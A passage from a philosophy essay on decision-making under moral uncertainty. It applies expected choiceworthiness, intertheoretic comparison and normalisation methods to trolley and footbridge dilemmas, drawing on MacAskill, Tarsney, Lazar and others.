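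An absolutist theory is not necessarily harder to outweigh than a threshold theory. Suppose that p is 0.5 and that the scores share a scale with consequentialism, which remains to be shown. If consequentialism is weighed against the absolutist theory, with its score of −4, MEC recommends pushing when X is above 5. If it is weighed against a threshold theory with K at 1,000, MEC recommends pushing only when X is above 500.5. A theory is absolutist if its own ranking never changes as X grows, however small its scores are.

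### A ranking without numbers

A deontologist may think all these figures are invented. She is sure that doing nothing is better than diverting, and diverting better than pushing, but sees no sense in asking how much better. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, thinks this is the natural way to read Kantian theories, which don't seem to contain finite degrees of right and wrong that one could multiply by probabilities.

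A bare ranking preserves all the theory's verdicts about cases where the outcomes are certain, and it adds nothing that the theory's supporters would reject. But it can't show that diverting is *nearly* as good as doing nothing, and the case for diverting as a hedge relied on that. MEC needs more than a ranking, but Tarsney's own method, which looks for options that are better in a probabilistic sense called stochastic dominance, does not.

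Scores can also be derived from how a deontologist ranks risky acts, such as a 1% chance of killing someone against a 2% chance of letting ten people die. If her rankings satisfy certain consistency conditions, a mathematical theorem guarantees that some set of scores reproduces them, even if she never chose any scores herself. But deontologists have reason to reject one of the usual conditions, transitivity, which requires that if A is preferable to B and B to C, then A is preferable to C. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. You may play golf rather than save a drowning child at great risk to yourself, and you may save the child rather than keep an appointment, but you may not play golf rather than keep the appointment.

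### The dispute over finite scores

Tarsney grants that a deontologist who isn't an absolutist can give her theory finite scores and average them. He thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. He also considers the result less appealing than either utilitarianism or Kantianism, because it sacrifices a great deal of simplicity to fit intuitions he finds very dubious. He makes these remarks in passing.

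Lazar is a deontologist who defends finite scores. For him, deontology consists mainly of moral commitments: people have rights, duties not to harm are more demanding than duties to aid, and we owe special care to those close to us. A score measures how strongly our reasons support an act, which doesn't favour consequentialism. But he rejects one familiar argument for maximising expected value, that it gives better results in the long run, because a deontologist doesn't justify what she does now by the results of a policy.

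His main argument is that moral reasons must be comparable. Suppose that the only way to save a national park from mining is to set off a bomb that will kill an innocent person. Someone might say that natural beauty and the wrong of killing can't be compared. Now suppose that the bomb is very unlikely to kill anyone. If saving the park outweighs this small risk, we can raise the risk little by little until the two are roughly equal, which means that they can be compared. So anyone who insists that they are incomparable must say so even when the risk is tiny. Since almost any choice carries some tiny risk of killing someone, a person who held this view could never rationally choose anything.

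This is a good argument against incomparability, but not against absolutism. An absolutist compares the park with the killing and finds that the killing is always worse. As she raises the risk from zero, she never finds the two options roughly equal, because even the smallest risk is too much. To persuade her, Lazar needs the separate point that nobody can live without taking such risks. The scores with a limited value of lives let her accept that point and remain an absolutist.

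In the footbridge case, the dispute is about whether saving enough lives would ever make it right to push. If the agent's deontology implies that some number would be enough, it gives the constraint a finite weight, K, even if she has never estimated it. Tarsney may still think it a poor theory, but that would be a reason for the agent to lower her credence in it, not to change its scores. If no number would be enough, a finite weight misrepresents her theory. If she is unsure which of these theories is right, she should divide her credence between them, because a compromise value of K would represent neither.

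### My killing and other people's

It isn't obvious that scores can capture a constraint, which forbids the agent to kill one person even to stop two murders. If every killing scored −K no matter who committed it, killing one person would score −K and standing by would score −2K, so the agent ought to kill.

The solution is to apply the weight only to killings she commits herself. The two murders then count as deaths she allows, so standing by scores −2, and she ought to stand by as long as K is above 2. Lazar describes the weight as an agent-relative reason, one that applies only to a particular person or has special force for her. Such reasons are familiar outside the ethics of killing. For example, everyone has a strong reason to save a drowning boy, but his father has a stronger one.

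Penalising the agent's own killings isn't quite enough. If she will kill two people tomorrow unless she kills one today, all three killings would be hers. Killing today then scores −K and refraining scores −2K, so killing comes out ahead again. Many deontologists would say that she still must not kill today. To match that verdict, the scores must give full weight only to what she does now. With enough adjustments of this kind, scores can reproduce nearly any pattern of verdicts, which is why philosophers speak of "consequentialising" a deontological theory.

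But the adjustments don't explain why the agent must not kill. She gave extra weight to killings she would commit now because she already believed this. Colyvan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can identify the right acts without capturing the motivation behind a theory. Tarsney notes that a Kantian's reason for not lying isn't that lies possess an infinite negative quantity of something. This may not matter for MEC, which only requires a comparison of the options. It matters more when the agent is deciding how much credence to give the theory, because the case for a constraint lies in the reasons that the score omits.

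Some deontologists object that scores can also give the wrong verdicts. If someone recklessly endangers another person and by luck does no harm, she may still have wronged him, so her act isn't equivalent to one that was safe all along. Standard decision theory can't represent this difference, because the value it gives an outcome doesn't depend on how likely other outcomes were. Lazar includes the recklessness in the score. He thinks, for example, that a soldier who kills an innocent person acts more wrongly the more likely it was, when she fired, that her victim was innocent. This lets the theory represent the difference, but the agent can no longer score an outcome without first knowing the risk she took.

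### Sacrifices that are optional

So far, each theory has only ranked the options. Many deontologists also believe that some good acts are optional. Kaczmarek and Lloyd present a trolley case called Self Sacrifice in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*. A trolley is heading for five strangers, and you can stop it only by putting your legs in its path and losing them. Common-sense morality implies that you may do this but don't have to. Suppose you find this view credible but give some credence to a demanding theory on which failing to save the five would be seriously wrong.

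To apply MEC, you need to know how common-sense morality ranks the two options, and no answer works:

- If saving the five ranks higher, both theories favour it, so MEC requires you to give up your legs.
- If keeping your legs ranks higher, because you have strong reasons to protect your own body, MEC requires one option or the other, depending on the sizes of the gaps. Common-sense morality then appears to *recommend* keeping your legs, when it only allows you to.
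- If the two options are equal, the demanding theory breaks the tie, and MEC requires you to give up your legs even if you think that theory very unlikely.

Apart from exact ties, then, MEC always requires a single option, even if you are almost certain that morality leaves you free to choose.

Lazar identifies the cause with three trolley cases. You may divert a trolley from ten people onto two. You may save your son from one trolley rather than save ten strangers from another. But you may not divert a trolley from your son onto two people. These verdicts are inconsistent on a single scale, because if saving ten outweighs killing two, and saving your son outweighs saving ten, then saving your son should outweigh killing two. Lazar concludes that reasons have both justifying strength, the power to make an act permissible, and requiring strength, the power to make it obligatory. He had already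 argued in *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* (2017) that changing the scores alone can't accommodate such permissions.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd apply the same distinction to moral uncertainty. An option is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. They represent the common-sense view with Daniel Muñoz's theory, on which your right to your own body justifies keeping your legs but never requires you to. They assume you would have to give up your legs if ten people were on the track. They represent the demanding view with Peter Singer's utilitarianism, on which justifying and requiring strength are always equal.

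| | Muñoz's theory | Singer's theory | Average at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your legs | Requiring 0.5, justifying 10 | Requiring 0.5, justifying 0.5 | Requiring 0.5, justifying 5.25 |
| Save the five | Requiring 5, justifying 5 | Requiring 5, justifying 5 | Requiring 5, justifying 5 |

Their method, Expected Balance of Reasons, averages each strength separately and then applies the same test for permissibility. At p = 0.5, keeping your legs has a justifying strength of 5.25, just above the 5 it has to match, so both options are appropriate. With eight people on the track, it would have to match 8, and you ought to save them. With five people, you also ought to save them once p, your credence in Singer's theory, passes about 0.53.

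When the two strengths never differ, the method gives the same answers as MEC. But it can be far too permissive. Kaczmarek and Lloyd imagine an option that all your theories give you strong reason to avoid. One of those theories, in which you have a credence of only 0.1%, also gives the option an enormous justifying strength, which raises the average enough to make the option appropriate. They reply that the option is still much worse than the alternative and propose calling it "suber-appropriate", but the method still counts it as appropriate.

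Permissions matter in one-versus-many cases too. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer write in *Lesser-Evil Justifications* that most non-consequentialists think an agent who may infringe someone's rights to prevent a much greater harm usually doesn't have to. Helen Frowe argues that the agent almost always must. On the majority view, a bystander may turn the trolley from five people onto one or leave it alone. Lazar and Graham discuss such permissions in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* (2021). The burden on the bystander doesn't seem to explain them, since turning a switch is a very small burden compared with losing her legs. The two strengths can still represent these permissions, because saving five lives might justify killing one without requiring it.

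### Scoring sets of options

Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, propose a different remedy. They imagine Sue, who has received $30,000. She is 99% sure that she may spend it as she likes and 1% sure that she must give it all to charity, though she thinks keeping it would be only a minor wrong even then. Both views permit her to give everything away, so if she should minimise her expected wrongdoing, she has to give away all $30,000 because of a theory she hardly believes.

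Barry and Tomlin think this overlooks the importance of Sue's freedom to choose under the more permissive view, on which giving the money away and keeping it are equally permissible. They therefore score whole sets of options. Under each theory, a set's score is the average wrongness of its options plus a penalty if the set leaves the agent too little freedom. The agent weights these scores by her credence in each theory and may choose any option from the set that scores highest.

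In the example, the agent gives 40% credence to a consequentialist theory on which option A is right, B is slightly wrong (−1) and C is gravely wrong (−20). The agent gives the other 60% to a theory on which all three options are permissible and having a choice is valuable.

| Permitted options | Consequentialist theory (40%) | Permissive theory (60%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | −10 | −6 |
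| A or B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B or C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

She may do either A or B. The same method would let some bystanders leave the trolley alone. Suppose a bystander has credence p in consequentialism, which scores doing nothing 4 points below turning the trolley. Her deontology permits both, but subtracts s points from any set of permitted options that contains only one. Allowing both then scores −2p, and requiring her to turn the trolley scores −s(1 − p). At p = 0.5, she may leave it alone if s is greater than 2.

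The approach requires a great deal of information, because the agent must compare both wrongness and the value of freedom across theories, and ideally compare wrongness with freedom as well. Barry and Tomlin admit that they don't know whether this is possible. They also describe a case in which the sets {D, E} and {D, F} tie for the highest score, while {D, E, F} scores lower. An agent who may pick either of the tied sets can in practice do any of the three things, even though the set containing all three scored lower.

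The method averages over the options in a set because adding would treat a thousand trivial wrongs as equal to one terrible wrong, even though the agent can commit only one of the trivial wrongs. But averaging lets harmless options offset a grave wrong. If the agent lists 99 harmless variations on A alongside C, the consequentialist score for the set is only −0.2, and even a mild preference for freedom could then make C permissible. So the method works only if there is a principled way to count options, just as My Favourite Theory needs a principled way to count theories.

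### A missing option

An agent can also mislead herself in a simpler way, by leaving out an option when she describes her choice. Barry and Tomlin use a case called Emergency to argue against following a single theory, but it can also illustrate this mistake. Ten people are drowning, and Sue can kill one person to save all ten, mildly harm one person to save eight, or do nothing. She is unsure whether to believe a form of consequentialism or a theory that distinguishes doing harm from allowing it.

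| | Kill one to save ten | Mildly harm one to save eight | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 0 | −2 | −20 |
| Non-consequentialism | −20 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose that p is 0.51. If Sue considers only killing and doing nothing, killing averages −9.8 and doing nothing averages −10.2, so she kills someone. If she also considers mildly harming one person to save eight, that option scores −2 and is by far the best. It would still be the best at any p between 0.1 and 0.9.

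Refining K would not have protected her from that mistake. Before scoring anything, an agent on a footbridge should check whether she can shout a warning, signal to the driver, divert the trolley or jump herself. Philosophers rule out these alternatives when they construct an example, but an agent in a real situation has to rule them out herself.

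## Putting the two theories on one scale

Once the agent has chosen a weight for the constraint, the ratios between the deontological scores are fixed. In the three-option case, pushing the man scores four times as far below doing nothing as diverting the trolley does. The consequentialist scores have fixed ratios too. But neither theory determines how large its unit is compared with the other's, and MEC adds the two sets of scores as if they used the same unit. Ecoffet and Lehman warn that a theory scored in "micro-utils" would get undue weight against one scored in "utils".

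To see how much depends on this, multiply the whole deontological row by 10, so that pushing scores −40, diverting −10 and doing nothing 0. Changing only the −4 to −40 would have produced a different theory, on which pushing is forty times as bad as diverting. Multiplying the whole row leaves every ratio as it was, so the theory gives the same advice as before about every choice and every gamble. The averages nevertheless change:

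- Push one man: −1 × p − 40 × (1 − p) = 39p − 40
- Divert onto two people: −2 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 8p − 10
- Do nothing: −5 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = −5p

Diverting now beats doing nothing only when 13p is greater than 10, and pushing beats diverting only when 31p is greater than 30.

| Deontological row multiplied by | Divert rather than do nothing if p is above | Push rather than divert if p is above | Verdict at p = 0.5 |
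|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.23 | Push |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Divert |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.97 | Do nothing |

An agent who thinks the theories are equally likely can therefore get any of the three verdicts by changing a unit that neither theory supplies. She needs an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how much is at stake in a choice according to one theory compared with another.

### The case against comparing

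Some philosophers think such comparisons are impossible. Edward Gracely took this view in the 1990s, as did Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman in their 2014 defence of My Favourite Theory. The externalist Brian Hedden agrees.

The most general argument for scepticism concerns where a theory's scores come from. Suppose a deontologist is indifferent between diverting the trolley for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of pushing the man and a three-in-four chance of doing nothing. Scores of −4 for pushing, −1 for diverting and 0 for doing nothing represent that indifference, since a quarter of −4 is −1, but −40, −10 and 0 represent it equally well. If a moral theory is nothing more than a ranking of options and gambles, no fact could make its unit larger or smaller than a consequentialist theory's. MacAskill and colleagues call this the arbitrary unit argument and credit it to Ittay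 Nissan-Rozen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the puzzle of what could make such a comparison true when at least one of the two theories must be false.

Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Someone is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness, and she treats one unit of each as equal. Under MEC, she should then adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999% sure of the average view. Hedden finds this crazy, and he argues that choosing another exchange rate between the units only changes the population sizes at which one view overrides the other. If two forms of utilitarianism are this hard to compare, comparing utilitarianism with a theory of rights looks hopeless.

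MacAskill and colleagues reply that a few bad cases can't show that every comparison fails, and that some comparisons seem obvious. If two utilitarians agree about everything except whether animals count, surely saving a human life matters equally on both views. We also easily understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous, even though it compares the seriousness of an act under two moral outlooks. The arbitrary unit argument would make both comparisons meaningless, so it seems to prove too much.

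A sceptic can answer that we are only comparing ranks. Laura, for example, may once have ranked theft close to jaywalking and now rank it closer to assault. But ranks alone wouldn't explain why it seems sensible to skip a factory-farmed chicken dinner that is probably harmless but possibly a grave wrong, because that judgement depends on how large the possible wrong is.

It is hard to see how the sceptic could reject all of these examples, but they are easy cases because the two outlooks in each share most of their content. Consequentialism and deontology share less, so comparing them is harder. Even if the sceptic is right that values can't be compared, the agent has no comfortable alternative, because My Favourite Theory goes wrong over a series of choices.

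### Two judgements the theories might share

One way to fix the scale is to find something the two theories agree on and give it the same score under both. For deontology and consequentialism, there are two candidates. Suppose p is 0.6 and the agent's deontology is a threshold theory with K at 100, so killing one person is as bad as letting 100 die. Under consequentialism, killing one person is only as bad as letting one die.

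She might think the theories agree about how bad it is to let someone die. Each death allowed then scores −1 on both. Killing one person scores −1 on consequentialism and −100 on deontology, which averages −(0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100) = −40.6. Letting n people die averages −n. She should therefore kill one person only to save at least 41. The break-even figure of 40.6 is the arithmetic mean of the two theories' own thresholds, 1 and 100, weighted by her credences.

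Alternatively, she might think the two theories agree about how bad it is to kill. Killing one person then scores −1 on both. Each death allowed scores −1 on consequentialism but only −0.01 on deontology, which averages −(0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.01) = −0.604. Letting n people die is worse than killing one if 0.604n > 1, or n is above about 1.7, so she should kill one person to save two. The 1.7 is the weighted harmonic mean of the same two thresholds, 1 ÷ (0.6/1 + 0.4/100).

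| p | Lives needed if the theories agree about a death allowed | Lives needed if they agree about a killing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 61 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 2 |

A more precise value for K doesn't close the gap between the two figures. At p = 0.6, raising K to 1,000 increases the larger figure from 41 to 401. The smaller figure is the harmonic mean, which can't exceed 1/p, so it stays at 2 however high K goes.

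Both anchors correspond to recognisable moral views. MacAskill and colleagues describe Ursula, who used to think wrong acts were ten times as bad as wrong omissions and now thinks they are equally bad. She may have concluded that omissions are worse than she thought, and might feel horror at all the people she has failed to save. Or she may have concluded that acts are less bad, and might feel less blame towards people who have killed. They make a similar point about Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel's objection that utilitarianism leaves people without the dignity that comes from having rights. On one version of utilitarianism, nobody has rights, and a killing is no worse than any other death. On another, people have a right not to be killed and an equally strong right to be saved. Both versions rank every option the same way, but on the second, letting someone die is as bad as the deontologist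 thinks killing is.

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli once suggested a formula for picking the anchor. If two theories agree about the *ratio* between two gaps, the formula treats each gap as the same size in both theories. But in both of our theories, letting two people die is twice as bad as letting one die, and killing two is twice as bad as killing one. The formula would therefore make the theories agree about how bad a death allowed is and how bad a killing is, which is impossible unless K is 1. MacAskill and colleagues find the same inconsistency between utilitarianism and prioritarianism, and Sepielli has withdrawn the proposal. He also suggested defining a unit by a standard pair of acts, such as listening to music and killing for fun, much as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. Moral theories disagree too much about any such pair for that to work.

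Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, proposes comparing theories by their content, which includes both their scores and the claims that explain those scores. This is more promising for a sacrifice dilemma. If the agent's deontology consists of the ordinary reasons to save lives plus a separate reason not to kill, it shares the ordinary reasons with consequentialism, so it is natural to give allowing a death the same weight in both theories. If it instead starts from how seriously wrong it is to violate a person and treats failing to rescue as a much weaker form of the same wrong, it is better to give killing the same weight in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that looking for common ground works mainly for theories with overlapping values, and that it offers no obvious way to compare utilitarianism with Kantianism.

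An agent who can't choose between the anchors could give each an even chance, but she must first decide which theory's scale she is unsure about. If she holds the deontological scores fixed, she is in effect unsure between two consequentialisms, with credence 0.3 in each. Any death scores −100 on one and −1 on the other. Killing one person then averages −70.3 and each death allowed averages −30.7, so she should kill one to save three. If she instead holds the consequentialist scores fixed and splits her credence in deontology evenly between two versions, killing one person averages −20.8 and each death allowed averages −0.802, so she should kill one only if that saves at least 26. In both calculations, the version with the larger numbers has most of the influence on the result.

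### A scale outside both theories

MacAskill and colleagues think there is a fact about which scale is right. They propose that choiceworthiness is like mass, on the view that each object has a mass of its own, independent of how it compares with other objects. This view can distinguish our world from one that is exactly the same except that everything has twice the mass. If mass were only a matter of how objects compare, the two worlds would be indistinguishable, because all the comparisons would come out the same. Options likewise have a degree of choiceworthiness independently of how they compare with other options. This is a "universal scale" account, because a degree of choiceworthiness is the same thing whichever theory is true.

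The deontological row and the same row multiplied by 10 would then be two different theories, one an "amplified" version of the other. Comparing consequentialism with deontology becomes a matter of deciding how much credence to give each amplified version. They recommend deciding this as one would other moral questions, by using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments, and changing earlier beliefs no more than the new arguments require. By that standard, a lifelong consequentialist who comes to suspect that killing is specially wrong has no reason to revise her view of deaths allowed, so she should need 41 lives saved to justify killing one person. A deontologist who comes to suspect that failing to rescue people is as bad as killing them should keep her view of killing, so she should need only two. The two women could have the same credences in the two broad kinds of theory and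 still have to decide differently because they arrived at those credences in different ways.

This account explains what could make a comparison true, but it is less helpful for finding out which comparison is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how anyone could get evidence for one theory over another when they agree about every possible choice. It also doubts that rival theories use the same scale, since a theory's scores may be just a convenient summary of how it ranks risky options.

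Stefan Riedener argues that facts about what is appropriate under moral uncertainty determine how theories compare, rather than the other way round. Ross had suggested this view earlier, and Leicht (2023) describes Riedener's approach as constructivist in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*. Suppose the agent considers the two-option case with X at 5 and judges that pushing becomes appropriate once p reaches 0.9. The gap between the options is 4 points on each theory's original scores. For the options to tie at 0.9, the deontological gap has to count for nine times as much as the consequentialist one, so she multiplies the deontological row by 9. In the three-option case, that multiplier commits her to doing nothing if p is below 0.75, diverting if it is between 0.75 and about 0.96, and pushing if it is higher.

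MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the order of explanation backwards. Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of it to the very poor. It seems appropriate for her to give, but only because we already see that more is at stake on Singer's view. This is a fair objection to constructivism as an account of what makes comparisons true. Constructivism is still useful as a practical check, but only for someone who has a firm judgement about at least one case and can work out what it implies about others.

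### Rescaling the theories by a rule

If the theories really can't be compared, the agent may still want to take both into account. She can do this by normalising them, which means rescaling each theory's scores by a common rule before averaging them. This is meant to give the theories "equal say": a theory's influence on her decisions should depend on her credence in it, not on the arbitrary units used for its scores.

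Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that she equalise the range, which is the gap between a theory's scores for the best and worst options. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed in 2020 that she equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. Leicht proposes that she fix the sum, so that every theory's points across the options add up to the same total, as in an election where every voter has ten votes to spread among the candidates.

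In the three-option case with X at 5, none of these rules changes the cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75. Consequentialism's scores run from −5 to −1 and deontology's from −4 to 0, so both ranges are 4. Both variances are 26/9. The fixed sum doesn't allow negative scores, but the agent can raise each row until its worst option scores 0. Consequentialism then gives 4 points to pushing and 3 to diverting, deontology gives 4 to doing nothing and 3 to diverting, and both rows add up to 7. The rules also undo the multiplication by 10, so an agent who started with deontology's scores at −40, −10 and 0 would end up with the same cut-offs.

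This agreement results from the example's symmetry. With ten people on the main track, the rows no longer match, and normalising makes a large difference.

| Method at X = 10 | Divert rather than do nothing if p is above | Push rather than divert if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as they stand | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Equal range | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Equal variance | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Fixed sum, worst option at 0 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

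The choice among the three rules hardly matters here, but the decision to normalise does. It also has the odd effect that adding five people to the main track raises the credence in consequentialism that the agent needs before she pushes rather than diverts, from 0.75 to almost 0.9. Letting ten people die is much worse than either alternative, which widens the consequentialist range, so rescaling shrinks the one-point difference between killing one person and killing two.

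Normalising two theories doesn't show how they actually compare. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone unsure whether only humans count or animals do too. On both views, she scores a world with no sentient creatures at 0 and a world of 100 humans at 100. Adding 800 animals leaves the score at 100 on the humans-only view and raises it to 500 on the other. Equalising the ranges makes the 100 humans worth only 20 on the view that includes animals, as if counting animals made humans matter less. They therefore use normalisation only for theories that can't be compared, since there is no true comparison to distort.

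### Range, variance or a fixed sum

Sepielli objected that Lockhart's rule is arbitrary, because it equalises the gap between best and worst when it could equalise the gap between best and average. MacAskill and colleagues agree, and they add a case in which equal ranges fail to give equal influence. Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives down to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Her remaining 1% is in an absolutist theory on which nearly all acts are either permissible or wrong, and the wrong ones differ little in how wrong they are. If she equalises the ranges over all possible acts, telling a lie on the absolutist theory becomes as bad as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony on the utilitarian one. The rule then forbids her to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, and would do so even if her credence in absolutism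 were 0.000001%. Equalising the variance instead shrinks the absolutist scale, because a theory that puts almost every act at one of two extremes has a large variance for its range.

They also give a geometrical argument for variance. A theory that scored all options the same would never affect a decision. If a theory's scores are treated as the coordinates of a point, the theory's influence can be measured as the distance from that point to the nearest point where all the scores are equal. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. A separate argument, based on the idea of voting power from the study of elections, leads to the same rule. Both arguments depend on accepting a particular measure of influence, but they answer the objection that variance is just another arbitrary statistic.

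Unlike range, variance depends on how the agent counts her options. If she lists pushing the man with her left hand and pushing him with her right as separate options, the cut-offs at X = 5 fall from 0.25 and 0.75 to about 0.23 and 0.73. MacAskill and colleagues solve this problem by giving every option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size and leaves the variance unchanged. Their solution still requires someone to decide how large each option is before any splitting.

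The effect of fixing the sum depends on where a theory's scores start. Adding 10 instead of 4 to every deontological score leaves the theory's ranking and gaps unchanged. But the row becomes 6, 9 and 10, which total 25, and rescaling it to the same total as the consequentialist row shrinks its gaps to little more than a quarter of their size. The cut-offs fall to about 0.09 and 0.46. Leicht regards this flexibility as an advantage, since points can be spread almost evenly for a theory on which little is at stake and concentrated for one on which a great deal is. That is reasonable for a theory with a natural zero. For other theories, the agent must decide how evenly to spread the points, which means making the comparison she was trying to avoid.

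Leicht's method also works for a deontologist who ranks her options but doesn't assign them numbers. He suggests spacing the options evenly and giving the worst one 0, so that doing nothing gets twice as many points as diverting, and pushing gets none. If the consequentialist row stays the same, the agent diverts when p is between about 0.44 and 0.70. This range is narrower than the original 0.25 to 0.75 because even spacing puts diverting only halfway between pushing and doing nothing.

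### Which options to include

So far the agent has normalised over the options in front of her. When there are only two, this makes her decision depend only on her credences, however many people are on the track. Each theory has one gap, between pushing and doing nothing, and equalising the ranges sets that gap to 1 on both. If her credence in consequentialism is p, consequentialism adds p to the expected value of pushing relative to doing nothing, and deontology subtracts 1 − p, so she should push whenever p is above 0.5. Equalising the variances gives the same result, as does setting each theory's worst option to 0 and fixing the sum of its values.

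With two options, normalising gives the same verdict as My Favourite Option, so it is reckless in the way that MacAskill and colleagues criticised. They can reply that the agent should normalise only if the theories are incomparable, in which case there is no fact about which of the two possible wrongs is graver. This reply is consistent, but anyone who found the verdict reckless will probably take its recklessness as evidence that the theories are comparable.

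The alternative is to normalise once, over all possible options, and keep the resulting scale for every decision. If the only choices anyone could face were footbridge cases with between 1 and 100 people on the track, consequentialist scores would run from −100 to −1 and deontological scores from −4 to 0. Equalising the ranges stretches the deontological gap between pushing and doing nothing from 4 to 99. At p = 0.6, the agent should push when 0.6 × (X − 1) is greater than 0.4 × 99, which means when X is above 67, so the number of lives matters again. But if footbridge cases could involve up to 1,000 people, she should push only when X is above 667. Her decision in any one case therefore depends on the largest disaster she includes among the possible options.

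For a real agent, the list of all possible options has no obvious end. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, classical utilitarianism has no best or worst possible option, so it has no range to equalise. Equalising variance works for some unlimited theories, but only if someone assigns sizes to all possible options, and it isn't clear that there is a principled way to do that. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalise over the available options, partly because an agent can list them. But the exchange rate between theories then changes from one decision to the next. Sepielli pointed out that this can lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse, on every theory she takes seriously, than another series she could have chosen.

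Normalising over the available options also lets an option that nobody would choose affect the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of Abdullah, who must choose among four grant applications and is unsure whether all sentient creatures count or only humans. One applicant proposes cash transfers to poor communities, another a leafleting campaign for veganism, a third the local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans but harms some animals, and the last a migraine study that would inject rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals. The table gives each view's scores for the four proposals, followed by the averages that result if Abdullah finds the two views equally likely and shrinks the all-species view's range of scores to match the humans-only view's.

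| Proposal | All species count | Only humans count | Average without the rat study | Average with the rat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 12 | 5.6 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | – | −3.6 |

Without the rat study, both ranges are 10 and Abdullah should fund disease eradication. The rat study is worse than cash transfers on both views, so he will never fund it. But its score of −50 widens the all-species range from 10 to 70. Rescaling then divides the differences between the other proposals on that view by seven, and cash transfers come out narrowly ahead, so adding the rat study changes which of the other proposals he should fund. Equalising the variance produces the same reversal.

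To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest normalising only over undominated options. An option is dominated if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. The rat study is dominated, so Abdullah excludes it before calculating any range, and he funds disease eradication whether or not anyone applies to inject rats. Normalising over all possible options would also stop the late application from changing his choice, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that hopeless options in that larger set could distort the scale in the same way.

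Even with the repair, the agent's choice can depend on options she would reject. If p is 0.4 and X is 5 in the three-option case, she diverts the trolley. Now suppose that the large man walks off the bridge before she acts, so that she can only divert or do nothing. The method then follows the more probable theory, and she lets the five people die. His departure changes her decision even though she would not have pushed him. Removing dominated options can't prevent this, because pushing was the best option according to consequentialism. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this feature of their method and say that it would be reasonable to reject the method because of it. An agent who believes a particular comparison between the theories, such as one of the two anchors, avoids the problem because her scale stays the same when the man walks away.

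## When one theory overwhelms the other

When an agent uses the same scale for every choice, a theory she hardly believes may decide a case because it assigns such high stakes to the choice. This is swamping, which many philosophers call fanaticism. In a sacrifice dilemma, enough deaths on the main track can overwhelm the constraint against killing, but the constraint can also be severe enough to outweigh any number of deaths.

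### A thousand people on the track

In the two-option case with the current scores, pushing averages 3p − 4 and doing nothing averages −Xp. MEC recommends pushing when p is above 4/(X + 3), which is 0.5 when X is 5 but only about 0.004 when X is 1,000. Under MEC, someone who is 99% sure that pushing the man would be gravely wrong should still push him to save 1,000 people, because pushing averages −3.97 and doing nothing averages −10. Lowering p further only raises the number of lives required. If p is one in a million, she should push once there are about four million people on the track.

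The result changes greatly when diverting is an option again. With 1,000 people on the main track, she should divert rather than do nothing when p is above 0.001, but she should push rather than divert only when p is above 0.75, the same threshold as when X was 5. Pushing saves one more life than diverting however many people are on the main track, so increasing that number doesn't strengthen the consequentialist case for pushing over diverting.

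Equalising the variance of the two theories gives very different cut-offs.

| Method at X = 1,000 | Two options: push if p is above | Three options: divert rather than do nothing if p is above | Three options: push rather than divert if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as they stand | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| Equal variance | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.999 |

Under equal variance, an agent who is 20% sure of consequentialism lets a thousand people die rather than divert the trolley onto two. The cut-off for diverting it would still be about 22% with a billion people on the track, because the rule shrinks the consequentialist scores as fast as the extra deaths increase them. At the other extreme, an agent who is 99% sure of consequentialism kills two people to avoid pushing one.

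In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) argues that normalising prevents swamping only by making MEC insensitive to how much is at stake. He imagines someone who splits her credence equally between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. She should surely put far more of her time and money into helping people than into bowling, but normalising gives the two outlooks equal influence.

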